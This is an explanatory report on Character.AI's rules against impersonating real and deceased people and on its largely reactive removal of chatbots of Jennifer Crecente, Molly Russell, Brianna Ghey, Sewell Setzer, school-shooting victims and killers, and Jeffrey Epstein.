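# Character.AI's rules on impersonating real and deceased people, and the chatbots it removed

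## What did Character.AI's rules say about real and dead people?

Character.AI is an online service where people build chatbots and talk with those built by others. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded the company in 2021 and opened the service to the public in September 2022. Its chatbots are called Characters. A user gives each one a name, a picture, a description and a greeting, and a language model generates its replies. Many are based on anime, video games and romance fiction. Others are named after real people, some of them dead. The company's rules forbade impersonation, but in October 2024 it emerged that users had made Characters of three dead teenagers.

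Character.AI's rules about real and dead people are in two documents. The Terms of Service are the company's contract with its users and include rules of conduct. The Community Guidelines are a shorter, plain-language statement of what users may not create or post. According to Terms.Law (2026), a site that automatically scores companies' contracts, the Terms incorporate the Guidelines, so a user who breaks the Guidelines also breaks the contract.

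### How a user makes a Character

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examined the page for creating a Character and found only two required fields, the name and the greeting, which is the line that normally opens a chat. A creator can add a tagline, a description and a longer "definition" of how the Character should behave. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says creators also choose a profile picture. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) found that a third of the Characters it sampled had a long description and only 4% had a definition. For Characters with neither, the model has little more than a name and a greeting to work from. It can presumably use its training data to imitate a celebrity, but it has to make up details about a private person.

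New Characters are public unless the creator makes them Private or Unlisted. An Unlisted Character is hidden from search but open to anyone with the link. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that a basic keyword filter screens what creators type for things such as slurs and profanity. In the process they describe, creators don't have to show that the person portrayed, or anyone acting on that person's behalf, has agreed.

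The creator must accept the Terms once, when opening an account. In July 2023 this meant ticking a box, but by August 2024 a notice beside the sign-up button had replaced the box. By accepting the Terms, the creator promises the company not to impersonate anyone. The person portrayed is not a party to that promise.

### How many Characters portray real people

Nobody has published a good figure for the share of Characters based on real people. Two research teams have collected millions of Characters, and neither team's results give that share, but one team's come close enough to show that the number is large.

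Lee and Joseph, at the University at Buffalo, crawled Character.AI from July 2024 to January 2025. They started with creators featured on the homepage, moved from each user to the accounts that user followed, and took up to five Characters at random from each. They collected about 3.02 million Characters and analysed 2.1 million of their greetings, all in English. To identify Characters that belonged to a "fandom" (a fictional world or a real celebrity with a following), they extracted the names in each greeting, grouped names that tended to occur together, and had language models and then a human reviewer label the groups. Between a quarter and just over half of Characters belonged to a fandom, depending on how strictly they counted.

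Some fandom Characters represent real people. K-pop performers accounted for 6.6% of all interactions with fandom Characters, celebrities (many of them YouTubers) for 2.4% and athletes for 1.1%, a total of 2.2 billion interactions. A handful of very popular Characters could account for most of these interactions. The percentages also exclude interactions with Characters outside fandom.

A more important limitation here is that the network includes only names that occur in more than 25 greetings. A pop star easily meets that threshold, but a schoolgirl whom one stranger has turned into a Character almost never would, so we can learn almost nothing about private individuals from the 2.2 billion. That number also excludes historical figures, because Lee and Joseph put them in a separate category with mythology.

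The other, larger dataset comes from Kieserman and colleagues at New York University and Georgetown. Between April and August 2025 they scraped 5.76 million Characters by 337,863 creators, out of about 18 million Characters said to be on the platform. They started from the company's site-map, then collected everything public that the same creators had made. For close study they took the 1,468 most popular Characters and a random 1,000, all in English. Characters from an existing fandom made up 39% of the popular group and 57% of the random one, but the published breakdown does not separate real people from fictional ones. The team noticed that the site-map left out popular Characters impersonating real people, such as Elon Musk, and big franchises such as Harry Potter. They tried to fill the gap by going through creators' pages, but any count of real people from this sample would probably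 still be too low.

### The wording, version by version

In October 2024 the Terms forbade users to "impersonate any person or entity". The news site Futurism reported at the time that the Terms had not changed since at least October 2023.

Older versions of the Terms exist in court files. *Testimony of A.F* (A.F., 2025), Senate evidence from a Texas mother who sued the company over harm to her son, attaches a March 2025 motion in which the company asked a judge to send her case to private arbitration. The motion cites five versions of the Terms since launch, as Exhibits A to E. Her son accepted version C in July 2023, and the daughter of a second plaintiff accepted version E in August 2024. If the letters run in order of date, E was also in force when the three teenagers' Characters came to light. The motion quotes little besides the arbitration clauses, and the copy in the Senate record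 omits the exhibits. The impersonation wording of versions A to D has not been recovered, nor has any clause on likeness (a person's recognisable image or voice) that E may have contained.

The next known version is dated August 27, 2025. According to Terms.Law's paraphrase, it bars users from appropriating a real person's name, likeness or persona without permission, except for parody or commentary, and from making deepfakes with the voice features. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' policies, captured the same Terms and published 13 clauses from them, but withdrew all 13 because the quoted words appeared in none of its captures. ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the Terms by October 2026.

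ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition* quotes a rule from the Community Guidelines, captured on May 11, 2026, under the heading "Be Creative But Don't Impersonate". The rule bars users from impersonating public figures or private individuals, and from using "someone's name, likeness, or persona without permission or outside of permissible contexts". ConductAtlas (2026) found the same Guidelines text again on October 21. That later page's summary of the document lists impersonation among the things forbidden, but the dozen clauses it quotes do not include this one. The wording is probably right, though it calls for some caution given what happened to ConductAtlas' clauses from the Terms.

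The rule is also badly drafted because of its second "or". Taken literally, a user breaks it either by lacking permission or by stepping outside a permissible context, so a satirist who mocks a senator without asking would be in breach even if the context were permissible. Yet the Terms allow this, if Terms.Law has paraphrased them correctly. A rival company, Endearing AI, avoids the problem in its *Endearing Terms of Service* (2025) by joining the two conditions with "and". A user breaks that rule only by both lacking permission and stepping outside "a permissible context", for which the contract gives non-commercial parody and public commentary as examples. The wording is very close to Character.AI's, though nothing else is known to connect the two texts.

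Character.AI's Guidelines don't define "permissible contexts". Parody and commentary are the obvious candidates, since the Terms apparently allow them. Romantic fan fiction about a living singer, a history lesson or a memorial might also qualify, but users have to guess. The vagueness doesn't limit the company, because the Terms let it close an account at its sole discretion, even for a perceived breach of their "spirit".

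### Does a labelled chatbot impersonate anyone?

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has pointed out that a chatbot openly labelled as AI does not fit well as either impersonation or parody.

The scope of the October 2024 ban on impersonation depends on what "impersonate" means. The word usually means passing oneself off as someone else, and every chat on the site carries a notice that the AI is not a real person and that users should treat what it writes as fiction. If impersonation requires an attempt to deceive, the ban applied to almost no Characters. If speaking in someone's name is enough, it covered every Character of a real person on the site, including the ones with millions of fans. The company did not enforce either reading consistently.

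How much the label achieves is open to question. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a consumer-protection suit against the company, quotes a help page for users who suspected that a human was typing the replies. The company told them that "Characters are good at pretending to be real".

The later wording partly avoids this difficulty, because a ban on using a person's name or likeness without permission applies even if nobody is fooled. It protects the person portrayed, while a ban on deception mainly protects the person chatting. But the second half of Conitzer's point then applies, because the known exceptions are parody and commentary, and most Characters of real people are role-play, which is neither.

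### Four Characters, and what the rules make of them

One of the popular Characters in Kieserman and colleagues' sample casts the K-pop singer Jungkook as a chief executive and the user as his assistant, with a flirtatious opening scene. It had drawn about 25 million interactions by the time they collected it in 2025. This looks like a plain breach of the August 2025 Terms, unless the singer agreed to it. The Character doesn't mock or comment on anything. Characters like it were publicly known. eSafety's *Character.AI*, from Australia's online safety regulator, mentions that users can chat with Characters in the likeness of famous people, and the Kentucky Attorney General lists "celebrity personas" among the site's usual contents. If the company had applied its rule as written, it would have lost some of its most popular Characters.

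A Character of Oscar Wilde, who died in 1900, was still on the site in November 2026. Few people would object, and the company treats such Characters as normal: the motion that A.F. attached describes Characters as based on "historical or fictional figures". But it is hard to say why the rules allow him, because none of the known wordings mentions the dead. If "any person" and "someone" mean only living people, the rules don't cover Wilde, but they also don't cover a teenager who died last year. Otherwise, a Character of Wilde needs his permission, which he cannot give and which no known rule allows anyone else to give for him.

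The Guidelines protect both public figures and private individuals, so fame does not distinguish the two cases. Time since death might, as might having close family who could be hurt, but neither appears in the text. The only remaining basis for a distinction is the phrase "permissible contexts." The company might consider a chat with Wilde educational, but it has not said so anywhere users can find.

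A widow might build a Character of her late husband from his photograph and her memory of how he talked. The known wording of the October 2024 ban contained no exception for her. The later rules depend on permission, and she may feel that she is the person entitled to give it. His parents might disagree, and it is unclear whether his brother could veto it. In some US states, a person's right to control the use of their name and likeness passes to their heirs at death, which would help settle who can give permission, but no known version of the company's rules refers users to that right. No known wording treats a Private Character, which only she can see, differently from a public one. If she publishes the Character, the Terms make her its owner as between her and the company, but in the same passage, as quoted by Terms.Law, she grants the company a "perpetual, irrevocable license" to use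 it "for any purpose".

The last case is a private person killed in a crime, whom a stranger has made into a Character. The rules should be strongest here, and in one respect they are. The Guidelines expressly name private individuals, nobody has given permission, and the creator can't plausibly claim parody. A creator interested in true crime might claim commentary, but a chatbot that greets visitors in the victim's name offers very little of it. The rules are weaker in another respect because, as with Wilde, they don't say whether they cover the dead, so a moderator has to assume that they do to find a breach. They also give the victim's parents no special standing. The rule doesn't require the parents' consent, and they can complain only as any other member of the public can.

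## What happened when bots of three dead teenagers were found in 2024?

Jennifer Ann Crecente was an 18-year-old high-school student in Austin, Texas, when her ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006. On October 2, 2024, her father found a Character with her name and photograph. At the end of that month, the Telegraph, a British newspaper, found Characters of two other dead teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

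### The morning of October 2

Drew Crecente, Jennifer's father, runs a nonprofit against teenage dating violence in her name. His Google Alert for mentions of her occasionally turns up a spam site or an old news story, according to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024). Google sent him an alert at 4:30 a.m. on October 2. Loh reports in Business Insider's *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* that he found it on his phone when he woke at 6:30.

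The alert led him to a Character with Jennifer's full name, her yearbook photograph and a button for starting a chat. Its profile described a "knowledgeable and friendly AI character" who could discuss video games, technology and pop culture and give advice on writing. None of this fitted Jennifer, but her uncle, Brian Crecente, founded the gaming news site Kotaku. Her father thought an AI-written biography might have mixed the two up.

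The photograph is harder to explain as a machine's mistake. The Daily Dot (2024) found that it matched pictures in news coverage of Jennifer's death, so whoever uploaded it had probably seen some of that coverage. The profile did not tell visitors that the girl pictured was a real person, as Futurism pointed out, or that she was dead. Her father did not recognize the creator's username. He did not start a chat with the Character, and none of the press reports describes one, so there is no published record of what it wrote in Jennifer's name.

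A counter on the profile showed 69. Loh took this to mean at least 69 chats, the Daily Dot reported 69 inquiries, and Futurism's *An AI Company Published a Chatbot Based on a Murdered Woman* reported nearly 70 people. Futurism's version is the least reliable, since one person can open several chats. The number is tiny for a site where popular Characters draw tens of millions of interactions. But Loh dates it to when Crecente found the page, before the family had told anyone about it, which suggests that the Character had been public for a while before Google indexed it.

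Crecente wrote to the company through its customer support form and received an automated reply with a case number. The Washington Post reports that he sent an email, which may be the same message. Adweek's *Character.AI Deletes Avatar of Murdered Girl After Admitting a Policy Violation* (2024), the first press report of the case, adds that as of 9:51 a.m. he had confirmation of an investigation, and that he had heard nothing more since. That confirmation could well be the automated reply. If Adweek gave the time in Atlanta, where Crecente lives, it was not yet 7 a.m. in San Francisco, where the company is based, and perhaps nobody there had read his complaint.

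That same morning, his brother Brian told his almost 31,000 followers on X that Character.AI was "using my murdered niece as the face of a video game AI" and asked them to help stop the practice. About an hour and a half later, the company replied on X, thanking him for bringing the Character to its attention. It said the Character violated its policies against impersonation and wrote, "We are deleting it immediately". When the Daily Dot tried to send the Character a question, the page was no longer available. The Internet Archive still had a copy of the profile.

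None of these reports includes the hour of Brian's post, so the time of the deletion is uncertain. It is also unclear which of the two complaints prompted the deletion. The company thanked Brian, but his brother had probably submitted the form before then.

Brian's wording seems to have caused some confusion. Adweek wrote in its opening line that Jennifer's likeness was "in a video game", but it was in a chatbot whose supposed interests included games. Both the post and that opening line also attributed the use of her likeness to the company. A spokesperson told Adweek that a user had created the Character and made it available to others.

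In its reply about this one Character, the company counted the chatbot as impersonation even though it was openly labelled as a chatbot and Jennifer had been dead for 18 years. Its rules had left both points open, and it did not explain either decision. Adweek quotes a policy from the time against "deepfakes or impersonation of any kind", which is broad enough to cover a chatbot of Jennifer, but also one of Oscar Wilde.

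### What Jennifer's father asked for

Crecente wanted the company to do more than delete the profile. He told Loh that he had asked it to keep all its data on whoever had uploaded the profile, and that he wanted measures to stop any other account from using his daughter's name or likeness. His brother Brian gave the Daily Dot the contents of a letter in which Crecente demanded that the company block any new Character based on Jennifer and objected to "commercial use" of a Character based on a murdered student. The idea that the company might be making money from her name distressed him more than the errors in the profile, which he told The Washington Post were beside the point.

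The request about data matters because if the company erases the creator's records along with the Character, relatives may never learn who made it, and any legal claim against that person becomes much harder to bring. Crecente was already considering his legal options. The block would have stopped people from uploading the same photograph again. Without one, he would have to rely on another alert to find out if they did.

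Crecente got the deletion, but there is no sign that he got an answer to his other two requests. Cassie Lawrence, a company spokesperson, told Business Insider that Character.AI used blocklists of names or words, which stop a matching Character or flag it for removal. Some of these lists were custom, so the company could presumably have added Jennifer's name to one, but Lawrence didn't say in the published remarks whether it did. Crecente told Loh that he had heard nothing from the company. The Washington Post's October 15 account doesn't mention any personal reply to him either.

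He told Loh he was angry about the position of other families, who "might not have a brother who has a background as a journalist". He thought such people were being harmed and had no recourse.

The events support part of this complaint. The company sent a written answer to Brian's public post in about ninety minutes, but gave Jennifer's father a case number in response to his private complaint. This doesn't show that the company would have left the Character up without the public post. The form and the post both went in that morning, and the deletion followed too quickly to tell what the form would have achieved alone.

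Brian went further in a blog post quoted by Futurism, asking, "Why is it up to the grieving and the aggrieved to report this". Faster and more courteous handling of complaints would have resolved much of his brother's grievance but not Brian's, because a relative would still have had to find the Character first. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation, similarly told The Washington Post that it was wrong for a company to ban something and then leave it up until someone it had hurt came forward.

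### Did the company apologise, or suspend the creator?

Accounts of the Crecente case differ on both points, and in each case the earliest reports support less than the later claim.

The company's reply on X, which the Daily Dot printed in full, contains no apology. Crecente told Loh that the company should have contacted him to apologise, so he had evidently not received an apology by then. Character.AI did apologise on X later that October, but Benzinga reported that apology as a response to the case of Sewell Setzer III, a Florida 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character. Fortune (2025) reported that users later made Characters of Setzer himself. The two stories were in the news within a few weeks of each other, so the apology could easily be linked to the wrong family. Nothing in the coverage from that month shows that the company apologised to the Crecentes.

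The claim about a suspension probably came from two vague statements. On the first day, the company promised on X and to Adweek, Business Insider and the Daily Dot to "examine whether further action is warranted". Kathryn Kelly, another spokesperson, then told The Washington Post that the company had "reviewed the content and the account and took action based on our policies". Kelly did not say that the company had suspended the account, though a reader could reasonably take her to mean that. Her statement would also be accurate if the company had looked at the account, left it alone and deleted only the Character. Whether the creator lost the account remains unknown.

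### The Characters of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey

Molly Russell died by suicide in 2017, aged 14. Brianna Ghey was 16 when two teenagers murdered her in 2023. The Telegraph discovered the Characters of both girls during an investigation, and neither family seems to have found them on its own. Other outlets picked up the story around October 30, 2024.

In *'A gut punch'*, a Sky News report, Carroll (2024) describes a Character with Molly's photograph and a slightly misspelt version of her name, which told users that it was an "expert on the final years of Molly's life". The misspelling may have been a mistake or a way around a filter for her exact name. IBTimes UK's *Digital Clones Of Deceased Teenagers Molly Russell And Brianna Ghey*, which also relies on the Telegraph, adds that the Character of Brianna, who was transgender, had the role of a guide for transgender teenagers.

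Jennifer's profile gave her a false career and didn't mention her death, so it could conceivably have come from a careless creator or a faulty program, with no harm intended. Whoever wrote the description of Molly, however, must have known who she was and that she had died. An "expert" on Molly's life is presumably someone other than Molly, so this Character is an odd kind of impersonation, and the later rule on names and likenesses would fit it better than the October 2024 ban does.

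Carroll also reports that users had been able to create a chatbot imitating Brianna's mother, Esther Ghey. Most of the coverage didn't mention this, and none of the reports describe what the chatbot was like. It was the simplest case under the rules because Esther Ghey was alive. The ban on impersonating "any person" could clearly apply to her, and she could complain on her own behalf.

### How many Characters, and how many chats?

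Accounts of the British case range from a few Characters to dozens. The contemporary reports support at least three: one of Molly, one of Brianna and one of Esther Ghey. The BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai* uses the plural throughout but gives no total, and Carroll doesn't give one either. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), which the British communications regulator published on November 8, refers to clones of "real people and deceased children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey". That wording could include other children, but the letter names none.

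None of these sources supports a figure in the dozens. IBTimes UK, citing the Telegraph, reports a recent rise in "digital doubles" of real people across the whole site. The larger number may come from mistaking that remark for a count of Characters of these two girls.

Carroll, the BBC and IBTimes UK do not say how many chats the British Characters had, and the figure of 69 is for Jennifer's Character alone. The British Characters could therefore have reached a handful of users or thousands. This makes some difference to how badly moderation failed, because a Character that almost nobody has opened is easy to miss, while one with thousands of chats would have had many more chances to be reported.

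### Three complaints and a familiar answer

Esther Ghey condemned the Characters, as did the charity that Molly's family and friends founded and the NSPCC, a British children's charity. Their complaints differed.

Esther Ghey spoke about the internet as a whole. She told the Telegraph that the episode was another example of how "manipulative and dangerous" the online world could be for young people, and she called on those in power to protect children from it. In the words Carroll quotes, she is concerned about children who are online now and doesn't mention the Character based on Ghey herself, though IBTimes UK presents her remarks as a comment on the misuse of her daughter's likeness.

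The Molly Rose Foundation criticized both Character.AI and whoever had made the Characters. Its chief executive, Andy Burrows, called their creation "a sickening action" that would bring more heartache to everyone who had loved Molly. The foundation accused the company of an "utterly reprehensible failure of moderation". It was assuming that some users will always try to make such Characters and that the company's job is to catch them. Burrows wanted stronger regulation of both AI and sites that host users' content.

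Richard Collard, who works on child-safety policy at the charity NSPCC, called it appalling that the site had let users create the Characters at all and blamed a lack of "basic moderation". The charity asked the government to bring in its promised AI safety regulation, with "safety by design" among the principles. This would mean building the service so that users could not easily publish such Characters. The charity also accused the company of pursuing growth and profit at the expense of safety and decency.

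Drew Crecente had made specific requests to the company, but the British complainants, in their published statements, directed their demands to the government and others in power. The Characters were already gone by then, so the company had none left to delete. Nobody appears to have publicly asked it to keep the creators' data or block the girls' names. Crecente had made both kinds of request four weeks earlier and received no answer.

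Character.AI told the BBC that users had made the Characters and that it had deleted them after learning of them. It told Sky News that it had deleted them as soon as somebody notified it. It also said that it took safety seriously and moderated Characters "both proactively and in response to user reports", which a dedicated Trust & Safety team reviewed. Lawrence had used nearly the same wording to Business Insider about Jennifer's Character at the start of the month. The company also repeated a line about "constantly evolving and refining" its safety practices from Kelly's earlier statement to The Washington Post. The only new claim seems to have been that it regularly expanded its blocklists.

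The company's website did not quite match the statement. According to the BBC, its safety centre described the Trust & Safety team as one the company was still building. The page may have been out of date.

Only the company's word supports its claim that it removed the Characters promptly, because the press reports do not give the time of the Telegraph's enquiry or of the deletions. In the replies that the BBC and Sky News published, the company also did not say how long the Characters had been on the site or whether it had acted against the people who made them.

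## Did Character.AI enforce its rules before anyone complained?

Character.AI told the press that it moderated both proactively, by finding and removing forbidden content without waiting for a complaint, and reactively, when a user, a relative or a journalist reported something.

The company made the same claim in a safety update that it announced on X on October 23, 2024, together with its condolences to the family of Sewell Setzer III. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* quotes the passage on Characters, in which the company describes "proactive detection and moderation of user-created Characters" using industry-standard and custom blocklists. The company also says there that it recently removed "a group of Characters" and will add them to its custom blocklists, but it doesn't identify them.

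### How a name blocklist works

Character.AI has not published its blocklists or explained how it applies them. Typically, when a user submits a new Character, software compares its name, and perhaps its description and greeting, with every entry on the list, then refuses any match or passes it to a moderator. The company can also check existing Characters against the list. Each comparison takes almost no computing power, so screening a large number of new Characters is not very hard.

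The lists seemed to work for some notorious names. On October 2, 2024, the day Jennifer Crecente's father found the Character of her, Gazetteer SF's *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, ‘Diddy party’ simulators* reported that Characters of Adolf Hitler and Elliot Rodger, who murdered six people in California, appeared to be unavailable. A Character called "Adolf_Hitler1488" was still available, but the site's chat filter suppressed nearly all its replies.

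A blocklist only blocks names that someone has added to it. Before October 2024, the company had no particular reason to add Jennifer Crecente, who was not famous. Under the procedure in the safety update, the company would add a name like hers after removing a Character of her. For most private people, a blocklist can therefore only prevent further Characters after someone has found the first one.

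Exact matching misses misspelled names, like the one on Molly Russell's Character. Software can search for near matches, but it will then flag more unrelated names. Some living women are presumably also called Molly Russell, and a flat ban on the name would stop them from making Characters of themselves. The company could avoid this by having moderators review matches, which takes staff time.

If a Character has someone's photograph but not their full name, the list may have nothing to match. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that the company checked uploaded images with PhotoDNA, a program that compares pictures with a database of known child-abuse images. The same technique might have helped here, because it could recognise Jennifer's yearbook photograph if someone uploaded it again, though it would miss a different photograph of her. Nomi, a rival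 service that also answered the regulator's questions, did not let users share their chatbots, so nobody could publish one of a dead teenager there.

### The Characters that reporters found

On October 24, 2024, the day after the company announced its safety update, The Daily Dot's *George Floyd chatbots pop up on AI site already facing criticism* (2024) reported two Characters of George Floyd, whom a police officer murdered in Minnesota in 2020. One had been used in more than 13,300 chats and the other in 1,047. The company said it had since flagged both for removal. It almost certainly knew Floyd's name, though it might not have known Jennifer's. When the reporter tried the Characters, the chat filter blocked many of their replies, but this apparently hadn't led anyone to review the Characters themselves.

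That December, Futurism's *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (2024) described Characters of children and teenagers killed at Sandy Hook, Columbine and other schools. Many used the victims' full names and photographs, and one had nearly 16,000 chats. Some simulations of the shootings had vague titles such as "Texas School" and listed victims' names only after a chat opened, so checking titles alone would have missed them.

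Futurism also found many Characters of the killers, including Rodger, whose name had seemed to be blocked in October. The site's homepage recommended a Character of a Columbine killer, which had more than 157,000 chats, to a test account registered to a minor. The company can't blame the number of Characters on the site for missing that one, because its recommendation system was promoting it.

Futurism emailed the company several examples, including three of the five Characters that one user had made of the Sandy Hook killer. The company deactivated those three, left the other two online and did not suspend the user. It seems to have checked only the examples in the email, although the other two Characters were on the same user's profile.

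Harrison Dupré's *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations of 14-Year-Old User* reports that only some of the victims' Characters disappeared after Futurism flagged them. In Forbes' *Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots* (2025), the company said that it had removed the Characters in Futurism's article and that their creators had broken the Terms. Both accounts could be true if the company removed the rest after the article came out.

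Futurism checked again in March 2026 and, with a quick keyword search, found Characters of the Sandy Hook and Columbine killers, Rodger and seven other attackers. One account had 24 Characters of real mass killers, with their names and pictures. Futurism did not report whether Characters of victims were still there. The second search is still stronger evidence than a single discovery, because the company had known about several of these names for 15 months and had said that such Characters broke its rules.

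Character.AI also removed Characters of Jeffrey Epstein, the dead sex offender, in October 2024, after Gazetteer SF asked about them. A year later, a reporter monitoring the site found one called "Bestie Epstein", according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Children and chatbots* (2025). It had over 3,000 chats, according to Gizmodo's *After Suicides, Lawsuits, and a Jeffrey Epstein Chatbot, Character.AI Is Banning Kids*. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children* says that the chatbot was easy to find and that the company removed the chatbots the reporter flagged. The company made a more limited claim to Gizmodo, that it had removed "a number of" them, some from the whole site and others only from the version for under-18s.

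If the company had followed its own procedure, Epstein's name would have been on a custom list by then. An entry for "Jeffrey Epstein" would not match "Bestie Epstein", and one for "Epstein" alone would also catch Brian Epstein, who managed the Beatles. A moderator could tell Bestie Epstein from Brian Epstein in seconds. The 2025 removals didn't solve the problem either, since Gadget Review's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios* later found role-play scenes with Epstein's name in their titles. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) describes the same problem with Characters of Hitler and Saddam Hussein. The company removed those a newspaper had reported in 2023, but similar ones were easy to find in 2025.

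The table includes the three teenagers from October 2024 and the Characters of Sewell Setzer, which appeared the following March.

| Date of report | Person portrayed | Who found the Characters, and how | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2, 2024 | Jennifer Ann Crecente | Her father, through a Google Alert | Deleted the Character after her family complained |
| October 24, 2024 | George Floyd (two Characters) | The Daily Dot, which came across them | Flagged both for removal |
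| About October 30, 2024 | Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey | The Telegraph, during an investigation | Deleted the Characters when notified, by its own account |
| December 2024 | School-shooting victims and their killers | Futurism, during an investigation | Removed some after an email, and later said it had removed all those in the article |
| March 2025 | Sewell Setzer III (at least four Characters) | His mother, then her lawyers by a simple search | Deleted them after lawyers and reporters got in touch |
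| October 2025 | Jeffrey Epstein | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, while monitoring the site | Removed flagged Characters, some perhaps only for under-18s |
| March 2026 | School shooters | Futurism, by keyword search | Gave no immediate reply |

Much less is known about what happened to the people who made these Characters. Gazetteer SF repeated a report by the news outlet Decrypt that Character.AI had suspended the creator of the Jennifer Crecente Character, but the company did not confirm this. Coverage of the other cases reports no suspensions.

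### Why the Setzer case matters most

Character.AI knew Sewell Setzer's name by October 2024, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over his death. On March 19, 2025, she discovered a Character of him on the site. *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide* (Nolan, 2025) reports that her lawyers then found several more with a simple search in the company's app.

Harrison Dupré counted at least four Characters based on Setzer, each made by a different user, and could open all of them from accounts registered to minors. They used his picture and variations of his name, and some openly mocked him. The lawyers said the Characters also offered calls in an imitation of his voice. One of the lawyers, Meetali Jain, described the voice as "eerily similar" in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026).

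The company deleted the Characters soon after Harrison Dupré sent it links. Jain's team had also notified the company, so it is unclear which message prompted the deletions. When Nolan checked, three were gone, and the fourth still appeared in the app but gave an error when opened.

The company sent both reporters the same statement. It said that users created "hundreds of thousands of new Characters" every day and that it had removed the ones the reporters flagged. It also said it was constantly adding to its blocklist to stop users from creating "this type of Character."

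Users make so many new Characters that it is unreasonable to expect a person to check each one. According to eSafety's findings, the company had 16 moderators at the end of September 2025, 11 of them contractors, in a trust and safety staff of 37. If users made 200,000 Characters a day and all 16 moderators were working, each would have to check 12,500, or one every 2.3 seconds over an eight-hour shift.

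But the volume doesn't explain why the company missed a name it already knew. Software can quickly compare 200,000 names with a list, and a moderator could have searched for Setzer's name every week, as the lawyers did once.

The company may have blocked his full name, and users may have got round the block with variations. One of the Characters was called just "Sewell". Blocking that name would also stop Characters of Anna Sewell, the author of *Black Beauty*, but the name is rare enough for moderators to check each match by hand. The Characters may also have been only days old, since neither report says when users made them. That would excuse the company for not finding them sooner, but not for letting four different users publish them.

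The company did not tell either reporter whether Setzer's name had been on its list. Either it had spent five months "regularly" expanding its lists without adding the dead teenager most closely associated with it, or the name was on the list and four users got past it. This case weakens the company's claim more than any other, because the company needed no tip-off or clever detection to know which name to look for.

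### What the company could remove in bulk

In December 2024, users noticed that Harry Potter Characters were disappearing. Harrison Dupré, in *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They're Not Coming Back*, found that many from *Game of Thrones*, the DC superhero films and *Looney Tunes* had gone too. Warner Bros. Discovery held film rights to all of these. Some of the deleted Characters had millions of chats, so Character.AI was willing to delete popular ones. It confirmed the removals in a statement that reused the sentence about "a group of Characters" from its October safety update.

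Nobody has established whether Warner Bros. asked for the removals. Character.AI did not answer that question directly, and Warner Bros. had not replied when the article came out. Character.AI did say that it acted swiftly on "reported Characters", and it mentioned the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law under which sites take down infringing material when a copyright owner notifies them. These statements suggest that Warner Bros. made a request but do not confirm it.

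Character.AI removed Disney's characters after Disney asked it to. Axios' *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025) reports that a Character.AI spokesperson said in reply to the letter that the characters were gone from the service. The spokesperson added that the company responded "swiftly to requests to remove content that rightsholders report to us". The Warner Bros. removal may also have followed a request.

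These removals show that the company could search the whole site for a long list of names and delete most of the matches, but not that it would do so unprompted. Most Characters called "Sirius Black" had gone, but "Sirius Orion Black" and "Husband Snape" still worked. Such crude matching, even when a major studio's copyrights were at stake, makes it more believable that Setzer's name was on a list and that variations got through.

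Fictional names are also easier to block than real ones. No living person is likely to be called Severus Snape, and a studio can supply a list of its characters. Character.AI receives no such list of murdered teenagers, but the names of the children killed at Sandy Hook are in public records and news reports, and Setzer's name is almost as distinctive as Snape's.

Early in 2025 the company also began limiting what minors could see. Harrison Dupré tested the limits for *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People*, using accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17. None of them could open Characters based on real people such as Jeff Bezos and Billie Eilish, or on fictional people from *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, but an adult account could open them all.

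So the company had some way of recognising Characters of famous people. It used this to protect young users but not the people portrayed, even though its ban on impersonation was supposed to protect them regardless of the user's age. If the limits were still in force that March, the company also failed to recognise Setzer when applying them.

According to eSafety's *Meeting with Character.AI* (2026), by September 2025 teenagers could reach only a narrow selection of Characters, which excluded any that other users had reported. Even this protection relied partly on complaints. In October, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s.

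### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

The public knows about all these Characters because enforcement failed. When a blocklist stops someone from making a Character of a murdered girl, only that person sees the refusal. If a moderator deletes one before anyone complains, that usually goes unnoticed too. The table would look the same whether the company had stopped a thousand such Characters for every one that reporters found, or almost none. Reporters also tend to search for the names most likely to make a story, so the Characters they find are not a representative sample.

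A random sample would not help much either. If 1,000 of the site's roughly 18 million Characters portrayed dead private individuals, a random sample of 1,000, like Kieserman and colleagues', would have about a 5% chance of including any of them. Researchers could test the blocklist directly by trying to create Characters under known names, but for this question they would have to use the names of real victims.

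Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, calls the company's approach "deeply reactive". Every case in the table fits this description, though cases that outsiders discover will nearly always look reactive. Better evidence is that Characters of Epstein and the school shooters reappeared after the company knew about them, and that it left up two Characters of the Sandy Hook killer when it deleted three others by the same user. The company probably did some proactive moderation, as the missing Hitler and Rodger Characters suggest, but its lists did not reliably stop even names it had already dealt with.

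Character.AI does not appear to have published a count of the impersonations it blocked or removed. ConductAtlas' *Content Moderation Commitment* found no enforcement mechanisms described on the company's Safety Center page in July 2026. The closest figures are in eSafety's findings, which count user reports that the company confirmed as breaches of its Terms between July and September 2025. There were 3,164 about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and abuse, and 642 about self-harm. The regulator did not publish a figure for impersonation, and these numbers cover only moderation that followed user reports.

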